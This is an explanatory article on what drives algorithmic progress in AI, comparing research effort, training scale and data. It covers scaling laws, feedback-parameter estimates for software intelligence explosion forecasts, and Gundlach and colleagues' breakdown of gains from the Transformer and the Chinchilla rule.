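# Research effort, compute scale and data as sources of algorithmic progress in AI

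## What algorithmic progress means and why its cause is hard to see

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a given level of performance. Researchers count that computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as addition or multiplication, and by 2024 the largest training runs used about 10²⁵ of them. The reductions come from new network designs, better training procedures and better choices of model size. The usual definition, as in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, also includes better training data, so the word "algorithmic" is somewhat misleading.

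Most estimates are that the compute needed to train a system of a given capability falls several-fold a year. If it falls threefold a year, a system that takes 10²⁵ FLOPs to train today would take about 4×10²² five years from now. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a government that controls only training runs above a certain size would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold, and that the approach would probably fail at some point. Forecasts of what happens if AI systems take over AI research also depend on what has produced the progress so far, because that affects whether more research would speed it up. Researchers disagree about the cause.

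### Loss, scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

A language model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, a developer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Loss measures the model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over the text. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

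No model reaches zero on real text, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues, in 2022, described the loss L of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, by the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the irreducible loss of the text and the other two terms are the errors due to a finite model and a finite amount of data. The training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D. If a developer divides a growing budget sensibly between a larger model and more text, the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of compute, so that every tenfold increase in FLOPs shrinks it by the same proportion. Regularities of this kind are scaling laws, and the power is the scaling exponent.

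Suppose, with invented numbers, that the irreducible loss is 1.7 and the exponent is 0.1, and that an old training method reaches a loss of 2.70 with 3×10²¹ FLOPs. With a hundred times more compute, 3×10²³ FLOPs, it reaches about 2.33. A new method reaches 2.70 with 10²¹ FLOPs and 2.33 with 10²³. On a graph with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the new curve is the old one shifted left by a factor of three. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3, because the old method needs three times the compute to match it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a run of 10²³ FLOPs with the new method has an effective compute of 3×10²³. The improvement in the loss itself looks much smaller, since with 3×10²¹ FLOPs each, the new method reaches 2.60 and the old one 2.70.

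The two curves in this example are parallel, but they need not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) FLOPs matches the old method with C. If f is the same at every C, the innovation is scale-invariant. If f changes with C, the innovation is scale-dependent, and a single figure for its gain means little without the size of the training run at which it was measured. Readers also need to know the reference algorithm, which is the older method used for comparison.

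Analysts cannot observe these curves directly in the history of released models. They see that models improved and training runs grew, use a scaling law to estimate how much of the improvement came from the larger runs, and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this procedure with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that remains after accounting for growth in capital and labour. Algorithmic progress measured this way also includes the effects of anything the analysts failed to count and any error in the assumed scaling law.

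### Two founding measurements

In the earlier of the two well-known measurements, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) avoided the problem by retraining old and new systems. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each matched that figure, and calculated the training compute by multiplying the FLOPs per image by the number of images each network had processed.

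By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half the computation per pass. This overall gain means efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. Better data can explain little of the gain, since the networks all learned from the same collection of images. The figure does depend on how the reference algorithm is treated. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

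*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) draws on published results for more than 400 models from around 200 papers, and adds 25 new evaluations. The dataset was then narrowed to about 231 models with a known publication date, parameter count, training data size and perplexity on one of three standard sets of text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). The main analysis includes at most three models per paper, which removed roughly 50 more.

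Their statistical model starts from the scaling law above and replaces N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

A model from a later year thus behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it did, and the fitted values of α′ and β′ give the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

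The equation represents algorithms only by the date, so the fit can show how fast the remainder grew but not why. The preferred version moves the curve left over time without changing its exponents, but versions in which the exponents changed with time predicted the data almost as well, so the published record could not show whether new methods had shifted the curve or made it steeper.

People often cite the study for its total, a 22,000-fold gain, usually with the wrong dates. Ho and colleagues gave the figure for 2014 to 2023, starting from the earliest model whose training compute they knew. Their performance data go back to 2012, and Gundlach and colleagues, among others, restate the total as covering 2012 to 2023. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the gain is 2.83-fold a year, which reaches 22,000-fold in just under ten years and more than 90,000-fold in eleven. Ho and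 colleagues themselves call the total a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, accounting for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

### How fast progress is now

Estimates for recent years are higher and vary much more. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) gives a personal best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. This includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant or reasoner. Over five years, the low end of that interval compounds to a factor of 32 and the high end to more than 300 million, so the interval is a very weak constraint. The error bars of the published estimates he collects are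 wider still, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

Part of the spread in estimates comes from method. One approach picks a level of capability, finds successive models that reached it with less and less compute, and draws a line through them. Aaron Scher did this in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, and one way of averaging his lines gives the 60× in the title. Such lines often rest on only a few models. Ho warns of this with the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply a gain of 5¹² a year, or about 244 million-fold.

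The alternative is to fit a statistical model, as Ho and colleagues did in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this after putting many benchmarks on one scale. Its main method gives an estimate of sixfold a year, while other methods in the paper give tenfold and twentyfold. The model assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date, which is plainly false. The resulting bias could be large, because the better-run laboratories may also have more compute. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists his figure alongside two others near threefold. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than "several-fold a year".

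The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Even at tenfold a year, one of the more modest estimates of progress, the later model should be about a million times more efficient. But Ho observes that the two designs do not look all that different, so much of the gain may come from something other than a long run of new designs.

### Why the cause is hidden

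The cause is hard to identify because all the inputs to AI development grew as efficiency grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites roughly 2.4-fold annual growth in the headcount of AI laboratories since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, and laboratories use such chips for trial runs as well as for final training. Developers also improved their data by moving from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text, and Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data.

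When several inputs all grow exponentially, a statistical fit can barely separate their effects. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency triples each year and the inputs grow at the rates just given. If added researchers caused the whole gain, each doubling of headcount produced 1.25 doublings of efficiency (the kind of ratio known as the feedback parameter in models of automated research). If larger training runs caused the whole gain, each doubling of training compute produced 0.68 doublings of efficiency. Both explanations fit the trend exactly, as does any mixture of them. Their predictions differ only if one input stops growing while the others continue, or if someone retrains old methods under controlled conditions.

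Compute makes the cause harder to see in two ways. One is that it sets the scale at which developers use an innovation. Suppose the hypothetical new method described earlier cuts the compute needed by a factor of three in training runs of 10²¹ FLOPs but by a factor of nine in runs of 10²³. If training compute grows fivefold a year, runs will grow from the first scale to the second in just under three years. Over that period, an analyst who compares frontier models with the old method will record a further threefold gain in efficiency, even though nobody has discovered anything new. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility for the measured trend, which the standard estimation method attributes to the passage of time.

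Researchers also need compute for experiments. They use this experiment compute, the FLOPs spent on trial runs, to find out which ideas work, and many ideas that look promising in small models fail in large ones. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas, and test them closer to the scale at which it plans to use them. If this is why progress has kept pace with compute, the gains are still discoveries, which more compute helped researchers make. A correlation between compute and efficiency is consistent with either explanation. A laboratory could tell them apart by keeping its final training runs at one size while expanding its experiments.

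There are three views of what causes algorithmic progress. The first is that it comes from research effort, so that researchers with enough compute for experiments keep finding improvements, and more research would yield more of them. The second, which Gundlach and colleagues defend, is that most of the gains come from a few innovations that save more compute in larger training runs, so the growth of training runs caused much of the progress usually credited to new ideas. The third, which Beren Millidge put forward in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), is that models now need less compute mainly because developers train them on better data.

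## The view that research effort drives the gains

People who credit algorithmic progress to research effort point out that somebody has to think of each improvement and make it work. In the mid-2010s the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a passage one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, which began to replace it in 2017, compares the tokens in a passage directly with one another. More computation lets developers train a bigger LSTM, but researchers had to design the Transformer.

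Most ideas are much smaller than that one, but there are many of them. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* claims that the field has produced more than 40, and lists 15 from the published descriptions of three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. One is a compressed form of a model's memory of earlier text. Another is based on Muon, a procedure for adjusting parameters during training, which the commenter credits with a twofold saving by itself.

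Hernandez and Brown's retraining experiments are probably the best support for the view. They held the target accuracy fixed, so the training runs they compared became smaller as networks improved. Their 44-fold gain therefore could not have come from a saving that appears only in very large runs. However, they tested only image classifiers.

### The idea-production equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the usual equation for this process in 1995, as a model of growth in a whole economy. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. With research effort written as R, it is

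(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of A, which is software efficiency. If A doubles, a laboratory needs half as many FLOPs to reach the same performance. In the simplest case, R is the number of researchers. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes what happens when a laboratory puts more people on the problem at once. At λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles the rate of progress. At lower values the rate less than doubles, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* refers to this as the "stepping on toes effect". The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. At β = 0, the same team keeps finding 10% improvements at the same pace indefinitely. At β = 1, its rate of progress halves every time efficiency doubles.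 (This β is unrelated to the β in the loss formula above.)

An "idea" here means a proportional improvement, so a trick that cuts the compute needed by a tenth counts the same in a crude system as in a refined one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines ideas the same way, but replaces R with a function of researchers' labour and experiment compute.

Now suppose that efficiency grows at a steady rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, which means that R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. If g_A and g_R are the growth rates of efficiency and effort, then

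λ × g_R = β × g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

This ratio, r, is the feedback parameter. With the invented values λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.4. After each doubling of efficiency, a team of fixed size would progress only 71% as fast as before, and the laboratory would need about 1.64 times as many researchers to restore the old pace. Efficiency would therefore double 1.4 times for each doubling of effort. The usual definition of r uses the total research effort to date. The two definitions agree when effort grows exponentially at a steady rate, because the total eventually grows at that same rate.

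Forecasters care whether r exceeds 1 because that determines whether the growth rate of software efficiency would rise if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. R would be proportional to A, since doubling the efficiency of the software would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A would therefore be proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β.

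Eth and Davidson (*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) illustrate this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. Their example starts with one AI researcher, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. The first doubling takes two papers. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop the growth well before that point.

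Eth and Davidson justify using the equation partly by analogy with economic growth, which stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. The equation can account for this pattern, which many alternative growth models cannot easily explain. They concede that most of their reasoning and evidence on this point is speculative or indirect.

### From two growth rates to r

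With the formula g_A/g_R, nobody has to measure λ and β separately. To estimate efficiency growth, Eth and Davidson start from Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed to train a language model halves about every eight months. They also cite an informal estimate that the cost of running a language model of a given quality halves every 3.6 months. The training estimate leaves out post-training, while the running-cost estimate includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so they use a halving time of about six months, roughly midway between the two.

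Their most detailed estimate of r comes from Epoch AI's earlier calculation for image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. To measure effort, Epoch AI counted distinct authors of papers on both computer vision and deep learning in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. The simplest way to get r is to divide the doubling time of effort by the doubling time of efficiency. Epoch AI used a statistical version that accounts for uncertainty and got a median of 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4).

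The estimates for other kinds of software vary widely. The last row of the table is Eth and Davidson's own rough calculation, and the others come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Authors of papers | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | Authors of papers | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 3.5 |
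| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.1 |
| Stockfish chess engine | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Algorithms in general | US programming jobs and computer science degrees | About 4 |

The chess estimate uses by far the most detailed record. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source program, estimate how much each new innovation improves playing strength, and Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent computing time. For each of the other fields it studied, Epoch had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so it could not check whether the equation fits the history. It therefore gives the most weight to chess, where r is just under 1 with a standard error of 0.15. Estimates of r for the US economy as a whole are only about 0.3. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a 28% annual improvement by roughly 7% annual growth in jobs and degrees, and probably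 deserves very little weight.

Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards. Post-training multiplies the gains from better training, which could as much as double r, and they think new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is that r is roughly 1 to 4.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate r for language models directly in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When they measure effort by counting papers, their central estimate is above 1 and higher than the one for image recognition. But they don't trust the count much. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network. These owe a great deal to computer vision researchers, whose work a count of language papers leaves out.

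Another estimate uses staff numbers from OpenAI, which grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, while training efficiency grew about threefold a year. Those two rates alone give an r of about 1.3, or slightly under 1 if experiment compute counts as a second input. The staff count leaves out academic researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r.

Ho and Whitfill doubt the equation as well as the data. Jones wrote it for an economy in which inputs and outputs grow by a few percent a year, and it puts no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress almost immediately, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

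All of these calculations put the whole measured growth in efficiency in the numerator, which treats research effort as the cause of the entire gain. If effort produced only half of the doublings in image recognition, r would be 0.7 there instead of 1.4. Epoch AI cautions that hardware has historically improved about as fast as software, and that the software gains may have depended on the hardware gains.

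### Compute multipliers inside a laboratory

Dario Amodei's account in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* fits the picture of a steady stream of ideas. He writes that every frontier company regularly discovers what he calls compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 lets a company get a result that used to cost $10 million for $5 million. Many multipliers are about 1.2, some are about 2, and occasionally a company finds one of about 10. Because these gains multiply, eight multipliers of 1.2 in a year would be enough for the fourfold annual improvement that he guesses, as would one of 2 and four of 1.2.

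He treats DeepSeek-V3 as an ordinary product of this process. With fourfold gains each year, he would have expected a model three to four times cheaper than the leading US models of about a year earlier. He also considers DeepSeek-V3 worse than those models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a training cost eight times lower would have been on trend. He credits its developers with real innovations, mostly in engineering efficiency, and says US companies were also cutting costs at the usual rate.

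In the dollar example, the saving is the same at both budgets, so Amodei is describing scale-invariant innovations. He gives no measurements showing whether real multipliers behave this way. His evidence that progress has sped up is also weak. The earlier rate he cites, 1.68-fold a year in 2020, matches the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. His guess of fourfold a year is for language models, so some of the apparent speedup may come from comparing different fields.

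### The double-counting objection

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes finds the fourfold annual figure hard to believe. Over seven years it compounds to a gain of about 16,000-fold, and he thinks even a generous reading of Amodei implies at least 3,000-fold. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, puts the gain from better designs and training procedures since 2018 at less than tenfold. His estimate excludes the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. He suspects double-counting explains part of the gap.

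In one of his examples, a laboratory's training run achieves 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. The laboratory buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the code and restore utilisation to 60%, which they could fairly describe as a 1.5-fold multiplier. If the purchase doubled the number of chips, the laboratory now does twice as much computation as it did originally, but an analyst who multiplied that doubling by the engineers' 1.5 would report a threefold gain.

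Byrnes makes the same point about quantisation, representing numbers with fewer bits so that chips can process them faster. If engineers adapt training code to a new chip that supports more aggressive quantisation, and this cuts costs by a factor of 1.3, the chip's higher rated speed already includes that saving. He adds that such gains are limited, since utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number needs at least one bit.

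Part of the disagreement is about units. Amodei measures progress in dollars, and keeping chips busy saves money, but it does not change how many FLOPs a training run needs. It is therefore not algorithmic progress as Hernandez and Brown or Ho and colleagues measured it.

One reader replied to Byrnes that Amodei had given fourfold only as the current rate, and suggested that growth in the number of researchers could have sped up progress. If the rate was 1.68-fold until 2020 and then climbed steadily to fourfold by 2025, the total gain over the seven years to 2025 is a few hundred-fold, far below 3,000-fold. Byrnes changed his wording slightly but kept his conclusion. He would have expected more easy gains to be available in 2020 than later, and he notes that three of Amodei's tenfold multipliers alone would make a thousandfold gain.

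The commenter who listed the fifteen innovations also collected published utilisation figures for large training runs. They range from 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019 to 55% for MegaScale in 2024, with PaLM at 46% in 2022 and Llama 4 at 39% in 2025. Because they vary by less than a factor of two, the figures were evidence against an earlier version of the essay, in which Byrnes had allowed up to twentyfold for engineering of this kind. They are consistent with his present claim that engineers work hard to recover what larger clusters lose, but they do not show that Amodei included such work in his fourfold figure.

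Gundlach or one of his co-authors replied that their study covered innovations only up to the first half of 2023, and that several later ones were important. Another reader had always taken compute multipliers to include better data. That would close some of the gap, but Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording suggests that they exclude it. Amodei's essay does not list the multipliers, so the charge of double-counting is plausible but unproven.

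### Training scale is missing from the equation

Estimates based on FLOPs do not double-count hardware gains. Their problem, and the weakest point of the research-effort view, is that the idea-production equation includes efficiency and effort but not the size of training runs. It treats efficiency, A, as a single number that only research can raise. If an innovation is scale-dependent, measured efficiency also rises when developers use the same innovation in a larger run.

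Suppose that measured efficiency is the product of I, which stands for what researchers have discovered, and C^κ, a power of training compute. Its growth rate is then

g_A = g_I + κ × g_C

and only g_I comes from new discoveries. For the previous section's hypothetical method, whose saving tripled when training runs grew a hundredfold, κ is about 0.24. With fivefold annual growth in training compute, that alone raises measured efficiency by a factor of about 1.47 a year. That would be about a third of a threefold annual gain on a logarithmic scale, and anyone who calculated r as g_A/g_R would credit it to the researchers at work in those years.

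The Transformer could not have saved compute at any scale if nobody had invented it, as defenders of the view can point out. But forecasters use r to predict what additional research would yield, and the Transformer's inventors had done their work by 2017. If its advantage over the LSTM kept widening afterwards because training runs grew, doubling the number of researchers in 2022 would not have made it widen faster.

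## The view that most gains come from a few innovations that pay off at scale

In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues at the MIT FutureTech laboratory, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened as training runs grew. The group tried to explain the 22,000-fold total of Ho and colleagues by adding up the gains from individual innovations. One member, Neil Thompson, had also worked on the earlier study. The newest version of their paper accounts for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The first version, from November 2025, and the abstract they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 both gave 6,930-fold.

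By one estimate, two changes account for 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, and a correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Both save more compute in larger runs, so their savings have grown as the training compute of leading models has increased about 4.2-fold a year.

### What single components are worth

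The study began with ablations. Gundlach and colleagues built a small "Modern Transformer" from the components that developers now use, and replaced individual components with older ones. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The components included:

- the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the parameters (Adam, against the older stochastic gradient descent, or SGD)
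- the normalisation that keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range
- the encoding that tells the model where each token stands in the passage
- the activation function, a simple formula applied inside each layer
- the schedule by which the adjustments shrink during training

Each component improved efficiency by less than a factor of four. A few, including Adam and the newer normalisation, improved it by a factor of about two, and most of the others by less than 1.5.

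The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured combined saving was only 7.9-fold. Refinements to the Transformer since 2017 contributed little of that. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the changes separating the Modern Transformer from a "Retro Transformer" with 2017 components should have produced a combined saving of 3.5-fold, but produced about 1.3-fold in practice.

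This is a difficulty for the view that algorithmic progress comes from many small multipliers. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was about two-thirds of what multiplication predicts. With the same discount, eight multipliers of 1.2 would give a gain of about 2.7-fold instead of just over fourfold. However, a company that tests each new idea on top of its current best methods has already accounted for most of the overlap, so the discount may not apply to Dario Amodei's multipliers.

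Gundlach and colleagues add estimates from other papers for changes they did not test. The estimated gains are about twofold from mixture-of-experts models (Transformers divided into many subnetworks, only a few of which process each token), threefold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The total for small models is still less than 100-fold, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained if the 22,000-fold figure is right.

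Some of the tested components are more useful than their savings in FLOPs suggest. Newer normalisation methods and schedules make training more stable, so runs are less likely to fail partway through. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the Transformer's comparisons between tokens, cuts time and energy without changing the number of FLOPs. But these gains cannot explain the missing factor, because the 22,000-fold figure measures the compute needed to reach a given loss.

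### The LSTM and the Transformer at increasing scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at eight sizes to see whether the gap between them changed. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 11.2 million, tiny by current standards. All the models trained on text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Each received 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop too early to reach the best loss for its compute. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, at four or more sizes of each design and used the trend to set it for the rest.

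The fitted scaling exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the Transformer's reducible loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. These exponents come from power laws fitted to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOPs upwards, after subtracting an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9 for the text from the measured losses.

With *a* and *b* as constants, the two curves are

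Transformer: L = 1.9 + a × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + b × C^(−0.067)

To match a Transformer trained with C FLOPs, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The compute-equivalent gain is the LSTM's compute divided by C, so it grows as C^0.39, or 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in C.

The gain can also be calculated from the LSTM's compute. A Transformer needs compute proportional to C^0.72 to match an LSTM trained with C FLOPs, so the gain grows as C^0.28, or 1.9-fold for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The table gives rounded values for both calculations, based on the fitted curves.

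| Compute (FLOPs) | Gain if the Transformer used this much | Gain if the LSTM used this much |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 | 4 |
| 10¹⁷ | 37 | 14 |
| 10¹⁹ | 220 | 49 |
| 10²¹ | 1,300 | 180 |
| 1.3×10²² | 3,600 | 365 |

The last row is for the compute of a frontier model in 2023, according to the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. Its two figures differ tenfold, although they come from the same pair of curves. An LSTM would need about 4.7×10²⁵ FLOPs to match a Transformer trained with 1.3×10²² FLOPs, while a Transformer would need about 3.6×10¹⁹ FLOPs to match an LSTM trained with the same 1.3×10²².

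The headline total uses the Transformer's compute, which is reasonable because the frontier models of 2023 were Transformers and nobody trained LSTMs of that size. But in the formal definition of the gain, f(C), C is the compute of the old method. Applying that definition literally at 1.3×10²² FLOPs would give 365.

The gap widened even within the range of the experiments, where Gundlach and colleagues measured it as about sixfold for Transformers trained with 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26-fold at the lower loss that Transformers reached with roughly 3×10¹⁶ FLOPs. By contrast, the Modern and Retro Transformers improved at almost the same rate as they grew, as did Transformers trained with Adam and with SGD. The gains from these refinements therefore seem not to depend on scale, at least in small models. The researchers did not run a separate scaling experiment for every component, so growing gains from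 some components could hide shrinking gains from others.

In the previous section, κ was the exponent in the relationship between training compute and measured efficiency when there are no new discoveries. For the Transformer measured against the LSTM, κ is about 0.39. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that growth alone raises measured efficiency about 1.9-fold a year, which is more than half of a threefold annual gain on a logarithmic scale.

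### From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule

The second large contribution came from correcting a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the rule in 2020, and it put most of any increase in compute into a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Developers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model used to demonstrate it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to his using small models and not counting some of their parameters.

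Gundlach and colleagues did not test this change experimentally. They assumed that the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct and calculated what a developer would lose by following the Kaplan rule. For a run of C FLOPs, the Kaplan rule gives

N = 3.6×10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 parameters and D = 4.6×10⁴ × C^0.27 tokens

Putting these into the loss formula gives the loss of the badly divided run:

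L_K(C) = 1.69 + 28,738/C^0.248 + 20.3/C^0.0756

Under the Chinchilla rule, the compute needed to reach a loss L is

C_Ch(L) = 5.4×10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

The gain M from switching rules is the compute of the Kaplan run divided by the compute that a well-divided run needs for the same loss:

M(C) = C / C_Ch(L_K(C))

A developer following the Kaplan rule with 1.3×10²² FLOPs would train a model with about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens of text, for a predicted loss of about 2.22. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would go to a model with about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. With a well-chosen split between parameters and tokens, a developer could reach a loss of 2.22 with about 3.5×10²¹ FLOPs, a 3.7-fold reduction in compute.

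The gain depends on scale but does not follow a simple power law. It is about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, falls almost to 1 near 10¹⁹, where the two rules recommend nearly the same split, and rises to about 7 at 10²³. The dependence on scale therefore does not come from the new rule having a steeper exponent at every scale.

These figures are based on the assumption that developers followed the Kaplan rule, but some didn't follow it closely. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For the same amount of compute, the Kaplan rule recommends about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. By the same loss formula, GPT-3 used about three times as much compute as it needed to reach its loss, and the Kaplan split would have used about eleven times as much as needed for its own. The calculated gain may well exceed what developers actually gained when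 they changed their practice.

### The breakdown for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combine these results for a frontier model of 2023:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

(The rounded factors give a slightly higher product.) The 352 is the gain from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer whose developer follows the Kaplan rule. The 3.7 is the gain from the Chinchilla rule, and the 2.6 covers the scale-invariant innovations. Because the factors multiply, their shares come from their logarithms:

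| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |

The scale-invariant factor is the product of roughly 1.33 for refinements to the Transformer since 2017 and an assumed 2 for mixture-of-experts models. The refinements the researchers tested themselves thus contribute less than 4% of the total. Forethought points to later work in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute, which would make the scale-invariant share even smaller.

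The breakdown implies a gain of about 1,730 for the Modern Transformer over the LSTM, excluding mixture-of-experts, which is about half the 3,600 that the fitted curves give at the same compute. Rounding may explain the difference, because changing the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.068, with everything else fixed, lowers 3,600 to about 1,500.

The 3,360-fold total falls short of the 22,000-fold figure by a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations could explain the gap. The gap would be a factor of nearly 28 if measured against the 90,000-fold or more that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for the full eleven years.

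The first version of the study also extended the calculation to 2025, when the trend puts frontier models at about 2×10²³ FLOPs, and found a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold. In its summary of the work, MIT FutureTech attributes 91% of this gain to the same two changes. Forethought used these figures to calculate that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs from 2017 to 2025, the gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. This rate still overstates the pace of later progress, since nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the initial switch to the Transformer.

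If the breakdown is right, large developers benefited from the Transformer far more than small ones did. Switching from an LSTM cut the compute needed by a factor of about six for someone training a model with 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and by a factor of a thousand or more for a frontier laboratory in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that new designs could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor developers, even if the designs are public.

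### The choice of reference algorithm

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the reference algorithm. Suppose a company trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same methods but more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the compute-equivalent gain of these models over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year. The study assumes that their gain over dense Transformers, in which the whole network processes every token, is twofold at every scale, so the company would show no progress measured against dense Transformers.

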